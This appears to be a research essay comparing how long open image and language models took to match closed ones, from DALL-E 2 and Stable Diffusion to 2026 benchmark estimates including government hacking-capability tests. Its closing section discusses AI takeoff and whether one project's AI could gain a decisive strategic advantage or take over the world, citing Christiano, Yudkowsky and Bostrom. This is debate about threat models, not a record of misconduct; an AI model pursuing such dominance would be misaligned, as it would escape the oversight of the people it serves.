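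This is decent evidence that the average person liked pictures from the two models about equally. It also suggests that versions trained further by outsiders made more attractive pictures than DALL-E 2 did. The evidence on newer official versions of Stable Diffusion is less clear, because version 2.0 beats 1.4 in predicted preferences but has lower win rates in HEIM for both prompt matching and aesthetics.

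### Stereotypes and unwanted pictures

HEIM also measures properties that matter to anyone who offers a model to the public, such as how often it makes inappropriate pictures. Lee and colleagues gave the models human-written prompts likely to produce violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing pictures, even where the wording was harmless. Stable Diffusion made an inappropriate picture for more than 10% of the harmless prompts. Version 1.4 has a win rate of 0 on this measure, against 0.8 for DALL-E 2. This fits the two release strategies, since OpenAI filtered its training data and its users' prompts.

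DALL-E 2 did badly on gender stereotypes. Lee and colleagues generated eight pictures for each prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a chef", had CLIP label each picture as male or female, and measured how far the result was from an even split. DALL-E 2's win rate was 0.1, against 0.54 for Stable Diffusion v1.4. This is surprising because OpenAI had changed DALL-E 2 in July 2022 to vary the people in such pictures and reported a large improvement. Perhaps the API did not apply the change, or the change worked poorly on these prompts. DALL-E 2 did better than Stable Diffusion on skin tone, with a win rate of 0.76 against 0.48. For that test, Lee and colleagues compared the pictures with an even spread over ten shades.

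### Imagen and the missing outside test

Google's evidence that Imagen was better than DALL-E 2 includes a human comparison as well as the FID. MS-COCO captions were no longer hard enough to tell good models apart. Raters judged whether a caption described a picture accurately, and Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4, compared with 91.9 for the original photographs, where "yes" counted as 100 points, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. Saharia and colleagues therefore wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories, including unusual colours, numbers of objects, positions, rare words, misspellings and text that should appear in the picture.

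For each prompt, raters saw eight pictures from Imagen and eight from another model. They said which set looked better and which fitted the prompt better, or that they were indifferent. The Imagen pictures were random samples, not selected for quality. Saharia and colleagues report that raters strongly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2, GLIDE, latent diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP on both questions.

Google's finding that Imagen beat DALL-E 2 is probably right, given the large difference in FID and the size of the rater preference Google reports. But Google built Imagen, wrote the prompts and ran the test. It also used the same prompts to compare text encoders for Imagen, and raters preferred T5-XXL, the one Imagen uses. A model tends to do well on a test that its developers used while designing it.

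Google's test used the Munich group's earlier latent diffusion model because Stable Diffusion did not exist yet. None of these studies had raters compare Imagen with Stable Diffusion, so any comparison has to combine separate results. Google's raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2, and independent raters found DALL-E 2 better than Stable Diffusion v1.4 at following prompts, so Imagen was very likely better than Stable Diffusion at this too. The evidence that people liked Imagen's pictures more is weaker, because DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion tied on that measure.

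Google had published the DrawBench prompts, and Wu and colleagues ran their predictor on them. DALL-E 2 scored 27.16 and Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 27.23, another tie. Lee and colleagues took prompts from both DrawBench and the collection that Google published with Parti. Neither team could include Imagen or Parti, because outsiders had no access to the models.

The closest substitute for Imagen in the 2023 benchmarks is DeepFloyd IF, an open model with the same design, including the frozen T5 text encoder. In HEIM, its largest version came second to DALL-E 2 on reasoning, well ahead of Stable Diffusion v1.4, but was worse than v1.4 on photorealism and on matching prompts in general. It averaged 27.27 on Wu and colleagues' predictor, slightly above both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1.4.

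DeepFloyd IF had different weights and training from Imagen, so its mediocre photorealism is no evidence that Imagen's was mediocre. But its strength in reasoning fits Google's finding that using a large language model as the text encoder helps most with complicated prompts. If that strength came from the design, outsiders could copy it from the Imagen paper, and did so in DeepFloyd IF. Even so, DeepFloyd IF still trailed DALL-E 2 on this measure.

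## How long did the lead last, by each way of counting?

Stable Diffusion's weights became free to download 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Other defensible pairs of dates give lags from minus 37 days to more than 15 months. The lag depends partly on which model outsiders were catching up with. If the big gain in quality came before DALL-E 2, counting from April 2022 understates the lag.

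### Was DALL-E 2 a leap?

Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE, which OpenAI had published about four months earlier. Raters chose the more photorealistic of two pictures, or the one that better matched a caption. To judge variety, they compared two grids of 16 pictures for the same caption. They could always answer "Not sure".

| Question | Chance that DALL-E 2 beat GLIDE | 95% confidence interval |
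|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | 48.9% | 45.8% to 52.0% |
| Match with the caption | 45.3% | 42.3% to 48.3% |
| Variety | 70.5% | 67.7% to 73.3% |

The photorealism result is a tie, because the interval includes 50%. GLIDE matched captions slightly better, and DALL-E 2 clearly won on variety. Weaker guidance makes GLIDE's pictures more varied, but at a guidance weight of 2.0, where GLIDE came very close to DALL-E 2 on photorealism and caption match, its pictures were still less varied. DALL-E 2's better FID fits this result, since FID heavily penalises a lack of variety.

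The tie is believable because a developer has little reason to publish a test in which its new model looks no more realistic than its old one. But the model people used may have been somewhat better than the one tested, since Ramesh and colleagues took the showcase pictures in their paper from what they call "a production version".

The larger step had come with GLIDE. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) reports that raters preferred the model's pictures to those of the first DALL-E 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% for fit to the caption. GLIDE won even when CLIP had picked out the first DALL-E's best attempts. In a separate test, DALL-E 2 later beat the first DALL-E on photorealism 88.8% of the time, almost the same share as GLIDE, which is consistent with the tie when GLIDE and DALL-E 2 were compared directly. Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE on the same data as the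 first DALL-E, with roughly the same amount of computing power, so the gain came mainly from a better method.

FID scores show the same pattern. By Google's figures, the improvement from GLIDE to DALL-E 2 was only about a third as large as the improvement from the first DALL-E to GLIDE. By OpenAI's figures, it was less than an eighth as large, because Ramesh and colleagues give the first DALL-E a worse score, about 28.

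The public still had good reason to see a leap in April 2022. Hardly anyone had used the full GLIDE because OpenAI had not released it. Most people could compare DALL-E 2 only with samples from the first DALL-E, so they saw 15 months of progress at once. DALL-E 2's images were also much larger, at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels compared with GLIDE's 256 × 256. The standard FID test does not capture this 16-fold difference in pixel count because it uses the smaller size.

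If the breakthrough was generating photorealistic pictures from a written sentence, OpenAI had achieved it with GLIDE by December 2021, about eight months before Stable Diffusion. On FID alone, an open model had nearly caught up by April 2022. The latent diffusion model that the Munich group added to its paper that month scored 12.63, against GLIDE's 12.24 (lower is better).

### How far ahead of its closed rivals was OpenAI?

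Meta had a comparable model before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. In March 2022, *Make-A-Scene* (Gafni, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) described a transformer with 4 billion weights that generates pictures of up to 512 × 512 pixels, token by token. The user can add a rough sketch of the layout to the prompt. The model's FID without training on MS-COCO was 11.84. Ramesh and colleagues list that score among filtered results, where GLIDE has 12.89 and DALL-E 2 has 10.87, so Make-A-Scene falls about halfway between OpenAI's two models. Meta trained it on 35 million pairs of pictures and text, less than a tenth of the number in LAION-400M.

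Gafni and colleagues could not run the first DALL-E, so they trained an imitation of it for raters to compare with Make-A-Scene. Raters found Make-A-Scene more photorealistic 81% of the time. The researchers compared Make-A-Scene with GLIDE only by FID, so there is no evidence on whether people would have preferred Make-A-Scene to GLIDE or DALL-E 2.

Midjourney also started before DALL-E 2 appeared. It launched a closed beta in March, four months before its public one, according to Latent Space's 2022 newsletter essay *How Open Source is eating AI*.

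Google published the Imagen paper on 23 May, 47 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and claimed better results on both FID and human preference. Saharia and colleagues call DALL-E 2 "concurrent work", and the timing supports them. They trained three diffusion models for 2.5 million steps each, after many smaller experiments with text encoders and network designs, and could hardly have started all that after 6 April.

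But Google did some of the work after OpenAI's announcement. Its DrawBench test includes prompts from an analysis of DALL-E 2 by Gary Marcus and two co-authors, which must have been written after DALL-E 2 was out. Google therefore probably spent part of the 47 days testing a model that was already finished or nearly so. As seen from outside, OpenAI's lead over Google in quality lasted at most seven weeks, and it may not have existed.

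Parti followed in June, less than three months after DALL-E 2. It predicts a picture token by token rather than using diffusion. Yu and colleagues trained it in four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion weights, and the pictures improved with each increase. By then, two Google teams had beaten DALL-E 2's FID with different methods.

DALL-E 2's lead over other closed models was clearly shorter than its lead over open ones, although Google's and Meta's researchers measured their own models and outsiders could not check the results. OpenAI was further ahead in access, since Google did not release Imagen or Parti. Among these rivals, only Midjourney opened its model to the public that summer, in the same month as OpenAI's paid beta.

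### The lags between closed and open models

Each total in this table is the sum of the days in each month, starting with the days left in the first month. For example, April has 24 days left after the 6th.

| Start | End | Arithmetic | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE paper, December 2021 | Latent diffusion paper, December 2021 | Same month | None |
| GLIDE paper, December 2021 | Stable Diffusion weights for everyone, 22 August 2022 | December to August | About 8 months |
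| DALL-E 2 announced, 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion weights for researchers, 10 August 2022 | 24 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 10 | 126 days |
| DALL-E 2 announced, 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion weights for everyone, 22 August 2022 | 24 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 22 | 138 days |
| DALL-E 2 paid beta, 20 July 2022 | Stable Diffusion weights for everyone, 22 August 2022 | 11 + 22 | 33 days |
| DALL-E 2 without waitlist, 28 September 2022 | Stable Diffusion weights for everyone, 22 August 2022 | −(9 + 28) | −37 days |
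| Imagen paper, 23 May 2022 | Stable Diffusion weights for everyone, 22 August 2022 | 8 + 30 + 31 + 22 | 91 days |
| Imagen paper, 23 May 2022 | DeepFloyd IF, 28 April 2023 | 365 − 25 | 340 days |
| DALL-E 2 announced, 6 April 2022 | Open model with the same HEIM win rate for aesthetics, between October 2022 and July 2023 | April to October, or to July | 6 to 15 months |
| DALL-E 2 announced, 6 April 2022 | Open model with the same HEIM win rate for matching prompts, none by July 2023 | April to July of the next year | More than 15 months |

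Most of these rows measure when people could get an open model of the same general kind, and are only weak evidence of whether it was equally good. The 138-day figure is the most likely to measure both, because Stable Diffusion v1.4, the version released on 22 August, tied with DALL-E 2 in predicted human preference. The 91-day figure is much less likely to, because raters never compared Stable Diffusion with Imagen, and the indirect evidence suggests that Imagen followed prompts better.

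The last two rows depend on HEIM's human ratings, in which Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 equalled DALL-E 2 on aesthetics. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 was built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Latent Space dates to October 2022. Lee and colleagues tested the models accessible to them in July 2023, so the match came between those dates.

None of HEIM's open models had caught up with DALL-E 2 at matching prompts by then. An open model outside the benchmark may have done so, and the raters may not have judged the April 2022 version of DALL-E 2. The figure of more than 15 months is therefore less certain than the day counts, but it suggests that a lag in one skill can last at least ten months longer than a lag in general appeal.

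### The open version of Imagen

Google did not release Imagen's weights but described its design in detail. Outsiders wrote a working version of the code in three days, according to Latent Space, but it could not produce useful images without trained weights. An open model of this design with trained weights did not appear until the following spring, when DeepFloyd, a research lab affiliated with Stability AI, released DeepFloyd IF.

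Stability AI's announcement of the model is undated, but Willison (2023) linked to the model on 28 April and described it as based on the Imagen paper. DeepFloyd titled its software package "DeepFloyd-IF (Imagen Free)" and named the paper as its inspiration.

The Decoder's *DeepFloyd IF is a crazy good text-to-image model* calls IF a replication of Imagen's architecture, but the largest version of IF's first diffusion model has 4.3 billion weights, while Imagen's has 2 billion. DeepFloyd trained IF on about a billion image-text pairs selected from LAION-5B (The Decoder gives 1.2 billion), slightly more than Google used for Imagen.

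On FID, DeepFloyd IF beat Imagen by 6.66 to 7.27, so by that measure the lag was 340 days. The developers computed the score themselves, and HEIM's raters found the model less photorealistic than Stable Diffusion v1.4, which had come out eight months earlier. One of DeepFloyd IF's selling points was legible text in pictures, but when Willison asked for a raccoon holding a sign that read "I will eat your trash", the model didn't get the words quite right. Outsiders could not test Imagen, so there is no way to tell whether DeepFloyd IF equalled it.

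DeepFloyd IF was also harder to use than Stable Diffusion. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Stability AI held back the last of its three diffusion models at launch, suggesting that people use an upscaling model from the Stable Diffusion family instead. That combination needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 6.9 for Stable Diffusion, so few people could run it at home. DeepFloyd IF still counts as open because anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights.

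The 340 days probably overstate how long it takes to copy such a model. DeepFloyd may have started well after the Imagen paper, and by then people who wanted to make pictures at home already had Stable Diffusion, so the work was less urgent.

### Which start date?

A developer's lead in time begins when it has a working model. OpenAI has not published that date for DALL-E 2, but it was probably between late December 2021 and February 2022. OpenAI trained the models that enlarge DALL-E 2's pictures using a technique from the latent diffusion paper of December 2021, so it probably finished them after the paper came out. External researchers were already looking for flaws in DALL-E 2 in February, although OpenAI may have kept improving it until April.

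Counted from then, the lag to Stable Diffusion's public release was roughly six to eight months. This is a little unfair to the open model, because it compares a closed model at the end of its training with an open one at its release. Stable Diffusion's developers had finished the version for researchers by 10 August. From one finished model to the other, the lag was between five and eight months, somewhat longer than the 138 days.

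The lead could also be counted from when OpenAI began using the model internally. About 200 employees had access when the company announced the model, but OpenAI has not said when that access began. Internal use matters little for an image generator, since OpenAI could not do much with one in private, but it would matter far more for a system that helps its developer build the next one.

If the question is what rivals could learn, the natural starting point is the date of the paper. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and published its paper in the same month, so counting from either date gives nearly the same result. With Imagen, outsiders got little beyond the paper.

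The lag was shortest when measured by public access, and for some people the open model came first. Someone invited in the first days of the July beta had about a month with DALL-E 2 before Stable Diffusion was free to download. Someone who never got an invitation could run Stable Diffusion five weeks before they could sign up for DALL-E 2. A developer who wanted DALL-E 2 inside an app had to wait until the API opened on 3 November, 73 days after Stable Diffusion's release.

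Latent Space starts counting earliest and puts the whole text-to-image "cycle" at two years, with a question mark. Its timeline runs from June 2020, with Image GPT, an earlier OpenAI image generator, to Stable Diffusion. That is a fair history of the technology, but it does not measure how long anyone took to catch up with DALL-E 2, because most of those two years passed before DALL-E 2 existed. Latent Space calls its timelines "highly cherrypicked".

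### Method, capability and control

The right way to measure how fast the method spread is to count from one group's paper to another group's working version. By that count there was no lag behind DALL-E 2, because the Munich group's paper came out about four months earlier. Later ideas also spread quickly. Stable Diffusion used a frozen text encoder within 91 days of the Imagen paper, which its developers credit for the idea.

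Another example is DreamBooth, which teaches an image model a new subject, such as someone's own dog, from a few photographs. Latent Space reports that outsiders had an open version after 12 days and cut its memory use by 79% in the next 25 days. They could move that fast because the release of Stable Diffusion had given them a good model to try it on.

The lead in capability is best counted from the announcement, or from the end of training where it is known, to the first open model that independent raters judge equal. By that count, it lasted 138 days for general appeal, 6 to 15 months for aesthetics in HEIM, and more than 15 months for following prompts. By the end of August 2022, the lead had arguably ended for someone who wanted attractive fantasy landscapes, but not for an illustrator who needed the right number of objects in the right colors and positions.

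People who worry about misuse care mainly about control, so they count from the announcement of DALL-E 2 to the day when anyone could make such pictures without the developer's permission. By that count the lead lasted at most 138 days, or slightly less if it ended when Stable Diffusion's weights leaked. Stable Diffusion's public release came only 33 days after OpenAI began selling access to DALL-E 2. OpenAI kept full control of DALL-E 2 throughout, but its filters could no longer stop a determined user from making a fake picture of a politician, because that user could switch to Stable Diffusion.

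Control can end long before the lead in quality does, because the open model only has to be good enough for the picture the user wants. Making a convincing fake of one well-known face is much easier for a model than the counting and positioning on which DALL-E 2 stayed ahead.

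## Is a lag of a few months typical?

Stable Diffusion's lag of 138 days was very short for its time. In November 2022, three months after its release, there was probably still no freely downloadable language model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in May 2020. Stable Diffusion's lag looks more ordinary beside those of language models in 2025 and 2026, when most estimates put the best open models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions of "matched".

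### GPT-3 and GPT-4

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier identified Gopher as the first model from any developer that was better than GPT-3. DeepMind, a sister company of Google, had Gopher by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. It did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders would have counted 19 months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months earlier than it did, so the gap between the finished models was probably eleven months or more.

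Cottier also identified Meta's OPT-175B as the first successful attempt to reproduce GPT-3. It came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just met his limit of 2%, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall.

OPT-175B was not open either, because Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved. Anyone could download BLOOM, from the research project BigScience, but Cottier judged that it too was significantly worse than GPT-3. GLM-130B, from China's Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu.AI, was probably better than GPT-3, but people had to apply for the weights. On 15 November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3, so the lag was probably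 more than 29 months.

He thinks the cost of computing power slowed the followers most, and after that the difficulty of finding people who could train such large models. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, 20 times Mostaque's figure for Stable Diffusion. EleutherAI, which also supported Stable Diffusion, tried to reproduce GPT-3 and failed. Its best model, GPT-NeoX-20B, used about a sixth of GPT-3's computation and performed significantly worse.

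Part of the lag arose because capable groups were not trying to match GPT-3. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and Cottier thinks they were slow because they had not realised how useful such a model would be. One commenter on the study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021. The comments also mentioned Redwood Research, an AI safety group that probably had people able to reproduce GPT-3 but had never trained a large language model. If these comments are right, publication dates overstate how long the most capable rivals needed, though not how long the public waited. Anthropic would also be a poor guide to other rivals, since it was founded by former OpenAI staff, and some of its staff had built GPT-3.

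The next big lead was shorter. A study by the research organisation Epoch AI, also led by Cottier and reported by TIME in 2024, found that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Llama also took more than a year to catch up on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming on unfamiliar tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open models of any size.

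### Epoch's average of three to four months

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open language models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it reported a lag of four months for the period since January 2026. Both figures are far below the 16-month lag for GPT-4, although the first covers the period when GPT-4 was released.

The difference comes largely from the method. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags.

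Epoch tests whether one model is significantly better than another by repeatedly resampling its benchmark results and recalculating the scores. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. When Epoch requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The 5% rule may also explain much of the disagreement about GPT-4. Epoch gives the March 2023 version a score of 126.0, with an uncertainty range of 121.5 to 134.0, so an open model could count as equal to it with a score well below 126.

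Epoch also counts the lag from a later date than the release of the closed model that was matched. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0. Counted from GPT-5's release, the lag is 256 days. But Epoch counts from the last day on which the closed frontier was no better than Kimi K2.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score on 18 November 2025, and if no other closed model had done so before, the lag is only 153 days, even under the stricter rule.

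This way of counting also shortens the 2022 lag. Stable Diffusion tied with DALL-E 2 in general appeal, so the lag would be measured from when a more appealing closed model appeared. If that model was Imagen, the lag falls from 138 days to 91, almost exactly Epoch's three-month average for language models.

Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at improving their scores on public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the real frontier may be ahead of the models Epoch can test.

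### How the choice of test changes the lag

In *How far behind are open models*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) measured how much the lag between closed and open models depends on the choice of benchmark. They used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. On each benchmark they set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded how long open models took to reach each threshold after a closed model first did. This gave them about 110 usable lags.

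Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones, probably because developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Some of the difference may come from how the models were tested. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse. Closed developers also had some access to two of the supposedly private sets, which would inflate their scores and lengthen the measured lag. Ihle and colleagues still suspect that the gap in real work is larger than on private benchmarks, because large closed developers have more customers and more varied data.

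Two government bodies have run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' hacking skills in tests without internet-wide targets or active defenders. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

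The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to software engineering. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It combined the results with a method from school exams that uses students' answers to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. In this method, a model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the results and compared the models' abilities.

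The website Artificial Analysis combines several demanding benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) used this index to find, for each leading open model, the first closed model that had scored at least as high. The table compares results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

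| Open model | Test | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's simulated network attack | None; worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
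| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was four times as long on CAISI's tests as on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. For both models, the lag was longer on the network attack, which requires many consecutive steps, than on the short tasks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A model may also get stuck because it cannot follow a long plan, even if it has enough hacking knowledge.

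The estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI's short-task and network results put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data showing that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Ihle and colleagues found that the gap had been growing since January 2025. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but its figures are too close together, and too dependent on the tolerance, to establish a trend.

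AISI's July figures also left open whether open models could match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large gains in hacking in April. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index. The same page gives a lag of about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, but that figure is much rougher because the test used only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture.

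### Image models after Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 3 in September 2023. A year later, *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), a study for Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, compared it with three rivals. The study collected more than two million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries. For each vote, a person saw two pictures and answered one of three questions: which they preferred, which had fewer odd or impossible details (coherence), or which better fitted the prompt. Only people answering the last question saw the prompt.

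FLUX.1 beat DALL-E 3 on all three questions. People can download the weights of some versions of FLUX.1, but the study used the closed "pro" version through an API, so this result does not show an open model overtaking DALL-E 3. The only open model among the four was Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, whose weights Stability AI released in June 2024.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen turned the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. If two models have scores p₁ and p₂, the chance that the first wins a comparison is

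$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

| Question | DALL-E 3's score | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score | Chance that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 24.17 | 21.99 | 47.6% |
| Coherence | 22.92 | 24.09 | 51.2% |
| Fit with the prompt | 26.76 | 21.40 | 44.4% |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium narrowly won on coherence, about nine months after DALL-E 3's announcement, and lost on the other two questions. An error also put it at a disadvantage by spoiling its pictures for 19 of the 282 prompts, nearly 7%. If it lost every comparison on those prompts, it won about 51% of the others on preference, which would be a tie. That is the assumption most favourable to the model, so its preference win rate without the error would probably be between 48% and 51%.

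The researchers also ran the model without its T5 text encoder, a type that helped Imagen with difficult prompts. The model may have lost votes on how well its images matched the prompt as a result, but we can't tell from the study how many. DALL-E 3's lead in coherence therefore lasted at most nine months, and its lead in general preference perhaps about as long. Its lead in following prompts probably lasted longer, as DALL-E 2's had.

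### Fast cases become famous

People remember Stable Diffusion partly because it came so soon after DALL-E 2. A two-year lag would have been less memorable, so well-known examples of open models catching up overrepresent short lags.

DeepSeek R1 shows the same problem among language models. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reached several of the same benchmark thresholds. R1 became as famous as Stable Diffusion, and Ihle and colleagues found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1's release. A forecast based on R1 alone would have been too optimistic about open models for the following year.

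Each lag in the next table is the time between the release or announcement of a closed model and that of an open model judged equal to it.

| Closed model | Open model | Meaning of "equal" | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Reached several of the same benchmark thresholds | 4.3 |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Same predicted human preference | 4.5 |
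| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Slightly higher ECI score | 8.4 |
| DALL-E 3, September 2023 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, June 2024 | Slightly better coherence only | About 9 |
| Imagen, May 2022 | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 | Better FID, by its developers' own measurement | 11 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Similar capabilities, by Epoch's estimate | 16 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Probably none by November 2022 | At least as good, with weights that anyone can download | More than 29 |

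The median lag is about nine months, twice Stable Diffusion's. The exact median doesn't mean much, because there are only seven cases and their definitions of "equal" vary widely. But only R1 had a shorter lag than Stable Diffusion, which suggests that the 2022 case was quicker than most.

GPT-3, by contrast, may make the typical lag look too long. One reader of Cottier's study suspected that GPT-3 had been unusually hard to reproduce and pointed out that smaller groups had caught up with DALL-E 2 much faster. Cottier attributed the difference mainly to the computing power required and to better chips. Without GPT-3 and GPT-4, the longest lag in the table is 11 months.

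A lag can be measured only when an open model catches up, so collections of measured lags leave out the most durable leads, those that have not ended. Ihle and colleagues' method has this limitation because it does not count a threshold until an open model reaches it. In the 2022 case, the missing lead is DALL-E 2's advantage in following prompts. Epoch's daily average is less affected because it also counts the days on which the best open model is falling further behind.

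For language models in 2025 and 2026, the most reasonable estimate of the typical lag is four to ten months. The shorter figures come from public benchmarks and Epoch's lenient definition of catching up. Stable Diffusion's lag of 138 days is near the bottom of that range. Lags of more than a year were normal for the leading language models until 2024, and they remain possible for individual skills.

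## Does a short lag mean a small lead?

Open groups came close to DALL-E 2 within 138 days, which could be taken as evidence that no AI developer can get far enough ahead to dominate the others. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputes this view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), after paraphrasing the argument for it. Its supporters say that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They therefore expect growth to be continuous and spread over many projects, which trade with each other and steal each other's technology. In their view, the leader will always face rivals that are "only slightly less powerful" and can form coalitions against it.

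A short lag doesn't guarantee a small lead, because a rival that is only a few months behind can still be far less capable if the technology improves quickly enough in those months. Much of the debate over AI takeoff is about how quickly AI will improve.

### Christiano's argument from money

People who hold this view often cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson. He expects a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That is still fast compared with growth of 3% a year, at which output takes about 23 years to double.

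Three years later, Christiano defended the essay in a written debate with its best-known critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote its central argument. Suppose someone can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because the owner would then have six months of enormous profits. Christiano applies the same argument to weapons. If the final AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier, gained a large military advantage, and used it to take the leader's property.

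This is a better argument than the one from short lags. In Christiano's example, an AI that could conquer the world arrives six months after one that transforms it. That lag is only a little longer than Stable Diffusion's, but the difference in capability is huge. His argument requires the owners of the earlier AI to have grown rich or well armed by the time the better one arrives, even if the difference between the two is large.

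Christiano's argument also depends on the field being crowded. He accepts that a large company can leap ahead where individual programmers used to set the records, and he explains AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, this way. Once an industry is investing hundreds of billions of dollars, he thinks, leaping ahead becomes hard because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He adds that it "could still happen", and that he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if the world's total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

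Yudkowsky raised the chipmaker Nvidia as a counterexample, since its lead let it sell chips at ten times their cost, by Christiano's estimate. Christiano answered that the lead had never been worth much, because Nvidia had not sold many chips, and he expected rivals to erode the markup. The market has since grown, and Fortune (August 2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported sales far larger than seemed likely in 2021. Christiano may still be right, since revenue does not measure markup and he had allowed for a general AI boom. But rivals have not displaced Nvidia in five years, even as the rewards for catching up have grown.

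### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on a single winner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that whether one project could win a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far the first project is ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and none will be far enough ahead to win that advantage. A takeoff of some months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

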